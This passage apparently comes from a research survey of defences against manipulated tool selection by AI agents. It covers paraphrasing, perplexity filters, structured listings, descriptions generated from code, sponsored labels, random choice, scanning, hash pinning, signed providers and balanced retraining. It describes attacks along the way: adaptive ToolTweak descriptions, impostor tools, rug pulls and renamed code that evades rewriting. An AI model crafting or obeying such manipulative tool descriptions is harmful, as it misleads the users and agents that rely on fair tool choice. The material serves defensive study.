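Sneh and colleagues tested paraphrasing against ToolTweak, their own attack. They used the system prompt to have the agent restate every tool description in objective language and then choose from the restated versions. On average across six models, this cut the selection rate of tools with the fixed persuasive text from 65.0% to 27.5%, not far above the even share of 20%. The selection rate under ToolTweak fell less, from 55.7% to 39.4%.

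An attacker who knows about the defence can undo much of its effect. When ToolTweak optimised its listings against an agent that paraphrased, its average rate rose again to 48.5%. On Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, the rate was as high as without the defence.

The fixed text consists mostly of assertions that a neutral rewrite would drop. ToolTweak instructed its attacker model to build bias into factual claims, which a faithful paraphrase keeps even when they are false. The agent also didn't change the tools' names, so a name like BestWeather would remain. The experiment doesn't show whether the factual claims or the names mattered more.

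Paraphrasing a tool's description also leaves its parameter schema unchanged, and in experiments by Li and colleagues, the schema affected tool choice more than the description did. If an email tool calls its recipient field `recipient_id`, a neutral rewording of the description would not help the tool unless it also explained the field.

Sneh and colleagues also considered rejecting suspicious descriptions before they enter a registry, using perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

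perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, based on the probability the model assigns each token after seeing the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Gibberish has high perplexity, so a perplexity filter can catch attacks that rely on strings of odd characters.

ToolTweak's descriptions are fluent, and their average perplexity was lower than the originals'. The two perplexity ranges overlapped almost completely, so any cut-off low enough to catch the attacks would also reject ordinary, well-written descriptions. The attack descriptions were much longer, and length and perplexity together separated the two groups fairly well. But a filter that used both would probably also flag honest providers' descriptions, because Anthropic advises providers to write detailed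 ones and many presumably use a language model to do it.

### Limits in fields instead of sentences

A registry can also control the wording of tool descriptions instead of leaving it to the provider. Wang tested this on nano and mini, using the pairs in which the praised tool's numeric limit was too small for the task. The test presented each pair in three formats: prose, structured fields with a separate field for the sales text, and structured fields alone.

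Nano chose the capable tool in 49% of the prose trials, 75% of the trials with fields and sales text, and 88% of those with fields alone. Counted in that order, the change of format added 25.6 percentage points and removing the sales text added 12.5. That makes the format look twice as important, but the split depends on which change comes first. Wang's other study had used the same listings in prose without praise, which completes the comparison:

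| Nano's choices of the capable tool | With praise on the other tool | Without praise |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 49% | 84% |
| Structured fields | 75% | 88% |

Deleting the praise from the prose would have gained 35 of the 38 points by itself. Nano could compare numbers in a sentence well enough when there was no praise next to them, and the fields helped mainly by weakening the effect of the praise. For mini, the format alone made no clear difference, while removing the sales text added 13 points. Wang made these comparisons after seeing the data, and they cover only four kinds of task.

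Fields did not solve every case. In file management, nano still chose the tool with the smaller size limit in 30% of trials with fields alone. Wang suggests that registries state limits in the units tasks use. Someone would also have to check the numbers, because a provider can lie in a field as easily as in a sentence. Wang did not test verification.

Each of these trials had a right answer. If five weather tools have identical fields, the model has no relevant basis for choosing between them and may choose by list position or the provider's name instead. Fields are therefore better at preventing wrong choices than at spreading calls across equivalent tools.

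### Descriptions written from the code

Another way to stop providers from exaggerating is to ignore their descriptions and write new ones from the tool's code. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in three stages. It first finds the code that a tool can reach. For example, one function for searching research papers can filter by year, but the tool that calls it never supplies a year, so the system drops the filtering code. A language model then writes a description from the remaining code, with the comments removed because a provider could hide advertising in them. Finally, an agent runs the tool to test the description's claims.

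The last stage catches the model's own mistakes. One draft description said that a spreadsheet tool would add a missing equals sign to a formula. When the agent tried a formula without one, the tool returned an error, and the system corrected the description.

Ye and colleagues tested the system on 52 tools from 12 MCP servers. An agent completed 84.1% of 208 tasks with the providers' descriptions and 87.7% with the generated ones, averaged over the four models that wrote them, so replacing the provider's text need not make an agent worse at its job. The cheapest commercial model took about 26 seconds and 1.3 cents per tool, a one-time expense.

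The evidence on security is thinner. The researchers collected seven known examples of poisoned or exaggerated descriptions, and none of the harmful phrases appeared in the generated versions. They checked this by reading the text rather than by counting which tools an agent chose.

Ye and colleagues also let an attacker rename functions and variables in the code, using flattering words short enough to escape the system's cut-off. Over 15 rounds, the renamed tool was chosen over the original between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. They stress that the rate showed no upward trend, but this is only partly reassuring because an attacker can keep the best of the 15 versions. The 67.4% may be partly luck, though, since the test used 12 tools with about four tasks each.

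In another test, the agent chose between two tools with generated descriptions, an original and a copy that the researchers had made worse. It chose the copy in 18.8% of trials when the copy lacked one feature, and in 41.6% when it lacked only security checks. The descriptions therefore contained much information about the tools' functions but little about their safety.

Generating tool descriptions from source code requires access to that code. Ye and colleagues sampled 20 servers and dropped eight because they were remote or required paid accounts. A provider that runs its tool on its own machines could publish one program and run another. There is also little in the code about the quality of the data behind a service, so an agent can't learn from a generated description whose weather forecasts are accurate.

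### Why a clean description leaves a learned preference in place

All these methods make the descriptions more alike or more truthful, but the model usually still sees who provides each tool. For two equivalent tools A and B, a simple version of the conditional logit model shows what remains:

log( P(A) / P(B) ) = β · (x_A − x_B) + (α_A − α_B)

Here x is 1 if a tool's description contains praise and 0 if it doesn't, β is the effect of praise, and α is the model's learned bias towards the provider. Removing praise from both descriptions sets the praise term to zero but leaves the provider term unchanged.

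Suppose β is 2.3, roughly Wang's estimate for all four kinds of praise on mini, and the model favours A by 0.4, an invented figure. If only A has praise, A gets 94% of the calls. If only B has it, A gets 13%. After cleaning removes the praise, A gets 60% in both cases.

Removing sales text from descriptions can therefore help the tool that the model already favours. In the second case, B's praise had more than offset the model's bias towards A, and B loses that advantage when a registry removes sales text. Chu and Hou saw something similar with skincare, where a single invented brand could overtake a famous one by citing a made-up clinical study. Newcomers shouldn't compete by inventing studies, but cleaning up descriptions doesn't necessarily make selection neutral.

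Hiding the provider's name would probably shrink the second term without removing it, as happened with website names in the searches Song and colleagues studied. An application could give the model neutral labels for tools and withhold the real server names. It would have to restore the names when a user asks for a particular company, and a distinctive description or parameter name could still reveal the provider.

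### Labels, warnings and prompts

An application can also leave the listings as they are and tell the model to be careful. In Wang's exploratory trials, a "Sponsored" label made four of five models choose the tool with sales copy less often, by 26 to 34 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3's share fell by only three points, too few to distinguish from zero. With the label, most models still chose the tool with sales copy more often than the neutral one.

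The label works only if somebody knows which tools deserve it. A registry's operator knows who has paid for placement, but payment records won't identify a provider that only writes flattering text about its own tool. The label would also penalise a sponsor whose tool is the best.

A general warning in the system prompt that some tools were commercial partners had less effect. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded to it, with a drop of 12 points.

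Song and colleagues found a similar pattern with learned preferences. In their two-product tests, five models chose the product from a preferred shop in 69% to 96% of trials, partly because they assumed that shop was cheap when no price was given. Telling the models that the web address had no relation to the price changed the rate by at most 1.3 percentage points, while telling them that the other shop was usually cheap lowered it by 7 to 23 points.

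The second prompt replaces one assumption with its opposite, which may be false, and whoever writes it has to know which provider the model avoids. With this prompt, four of the five models still chose the preferred shop at least 74% of the time, and only GPT-5.4-nano came close to an even split. Supplying the missing price also weakened the preference, and it is the better option when the price is available because it requires no claim about either shop.

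### Choosing at random among adequate tools

Blankenstein and colleagues observe that models can often tell which tools would do a job, even when they keep choosing the same one. They therefore split the decision into two steps. A small model, Qwen3-14B, reads the candidates' listings and returns every tool that can handle the request. The application then picks one of these uniformly at random.

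The draw removes the terms for praise and the provider's reputation from the equation above, so neither can raise a tool's chances once it has passed the filter. It also removes the effects of position and parameter names, provided they don't influence the filter.

Over 1,000 requests, 99.6% of the tools the filter returned could do the job (precision). It returned 88.6% of the tools that could do the job (recall), so it missed about one in nine. It returned exactly the right set for 69% of requests.

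The filter's misses matter most when few tools are adequate. When exactly two were adequate, recall was 0.77. The published figures imply that the filter returned both tools for 54% of those requests and one for the other 46%, which left no random choice to make. If it always dropped the same tool, the other would get about 73% of the calls, and the bias would come from the filter instead of the final choice. Blankenstein and colleagues consider the filter unbiased on average, but average recall can't rule out a bias towards one tool in a particular pair.

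With GPT-4.1 mini, the method made the tools' shares of calls nearly even in the groups the paper shows, except for one weather tool, which still got too few calls. The paper suggests that the model may have had trouble using that tool at all.

An even split has drawbacks for users. A fast, accurate service gets no more calls than a slow one that barely meets the request, and users' data is spread over more companies. An agent that had sent every message through one reliable email service would now use five, and if one of them is malicious, it gets a fifth of the messages. An application could weight the random draw by measured speed, price and reliability, but it would need those measurements.

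A provider can also gain calls by listing the same tool several times. Suppose five providers each offer one adequate tool and each gets 20% of the calls. If one provider lists its tool four times under different names, there are eight candidates, and that provider gets half the calls while each rival gets 12.5%. Drawing a provider first and then one of its tools would fix this, but only if the application knows which listings come from the same provider.

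The filter is also a language model that reads text from providers, so a false claim about a capability could get a tool past it, and a poisoned description could contain instructions aimed at it. Numeric limits like those in Wang's trials would probably be harder for it too.

### Scanners, fingerprints and verified providers

Security tools mostly look for malicious instructions, unannounced changes and impostors. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced an early example ten days after the company's first disclosure. MCP-Scan reads a user's MCP configuration, connects to the servers and checks their tool descriptions for hidden instructions and for references to another server's tools, which are a sign of shadowing. Part of the analysis runs on the company's service, so users have to share the descriptions with it.

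A scanner would have to compare a tool's description with what the tool does to recognise exaggerated praise. Ye and colleagues argue that even experts struggle with this unless they inspect the code. In their example, which involves two real servers that supply programming documentation, the description of one server's tool praises its quality and freshness and strongly encourages models to use it for any programming task. A model may then call that tool even when the user has asked for the other server. They also note that three well-known defences against injected instructions, StruQ, SecAlign and DataSentinel, failed against ToolHijacker.

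MCP-Scan also pins tools. It computes a hash of each one, a short fingerprint of its text, and alerts the user if the hash changes. This detects a rug pull, but it also flags harmless edits, such as spelling corrections. Pinning does not check whether the first version was honest.

The check has to run every time the application fetches the listings. The server that Pillar Security described in August 2026 changed its descriptions only after the third tool call, so a user who scanned it only at installation would have pinned the harmless version and missed the change.

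Neither scanning nor pinning proves who runs a server. Anbiaee and colleagues, whose impostor tools fooled most of the models they tested, propose that providers sign their listings and applications check the signatures. An attacker who copies a listing word for word still can't produce the signature without the provider's secret key. The security company Trail of Bits lists one such proposal, ETDI, which would add signatures to MCP using OAuth, a common standard for authorising access. Anbiaee and colleagues did not test any of these mechanisms. Signatures also need a trusted record of which key belongs to which company.

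A model's caution is a weak defence because attackers can exploit it. Claude Sonnet 5 often asked the user which provider to use. When an attacker added one tool with the right name and a copied description but unsuitable inputs, Claude asked in 22% of trials. With ten such tools, it asked in every trial. The attacker's tools received no calls, but an agent that interrupts its user every time is of little use.

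Verified identity stops an impostor from benefiting from a model's learned preference for a provider. It would also let the application group listings by provider, as the random draw requires. It doesn't reduce the preference itself, and showing the model a verified famous name might strengthen it, but the application can use the identity for both purposes without showing it to the model. Verified identity does nothing against honest-looking praise from a genuine provider.

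Most of this defensive work falls to applications and registries, where protection is weakest. In *MCP-DPT*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) sorted attacks on MCP by the component best placed to stop them, then compared the result with existing defences. Most defences concentrated on the tools, leaving gaps in the applications that run the agent, the network connections, and the registries and supply chain through which servers reach users.

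### Retraining the model

Balanced training data can remove a learned preference. Song and colleagues, who had used skewed training pairs to push three models towards or away from Amazon, also tried pairs in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time. The balanced pairs lowered Amazon's share of choices among equally good products from 54–63% to 50–52%.

In such data, the name does not indicate the right answer. A model that favours Amazon therefore gets some pairs wrong, and training reduces that preference. However, the initial preference was modest, and the same models might have needed more data to lose a stronger one.

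The method requires access to the model's weights, so a company that rents a closed model can't use it. The trainer also has to know which providers to balance. The experiment doesn't show whether balancing Amazon against its rivals would affect a preference for Booking.com, or whether the method works on tool listings. The method might fail against a planted preference with a narrow trigger, because ordinary training pairs would rarely contain the trigger.

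The same approach could in principle make models less responsive to praise in tool descriptions, if developers trained them on pairs of tools where the better tool has the flattering description in half of them. Song and colleagues varied only the source, so this is a guess.

### The defences side by side

"Untested" in this table means that none of the studies discussed here measured the effect.

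| Defence | Against steered selection | Against learned preference | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling the list | No effect on wording | No effect | Evens out position bias only |
| Paraphrasing descriptions | Partial: ToolTweak fell from 55.7% to 39.4%, but reached 48.5% after adapting | None expected while names are visible | Leaves tool names and schemas unchanged |
| Perplexity filter | No usable cut-off | None | Would reject ordinary prose |
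| Structured fields without sales text | Strong for nano on numeric limits: 49% to 88% correct | None expected while names are visible | Somebody must verify the fields |
| Descriptions generated from code | Removed the harmful phrases in seven known cases | None expected while names are visible | Needs the source code |
| "Sponsored" label | Cut the promoted tool's share by 26–34 points in four of five models | Untested | Somebody must know who paid |
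| Prompts | A warning moved one model of five | A neutral statement did almost nothing; an opposite claim cut 7–23 points | The opposite claim may be false |
| Hiding providers' names | Only against name-dropping in the listing | Weakened it in web search | Users sometimes ask for a provider by name |
| Filter, then random choice | Strong once a tool passes the filter | Strong once a tool passes the filter | Ignores quality and rewards duplicate listings |
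| Scanning | Can catch hidden commands, but not praise | None | Misses text that looks honest |
| Pinning by hash | Detects later edits | None | Accepts whatever the first version said |
| Verified providers | Should stop impersonation, but untested | None, though impostors can't exploit it | Needs a trusted record of keys |
| Balanced preference training | Untested | Amazon's share fell from 54–63% to about 50% | Needs access to the model's weights |
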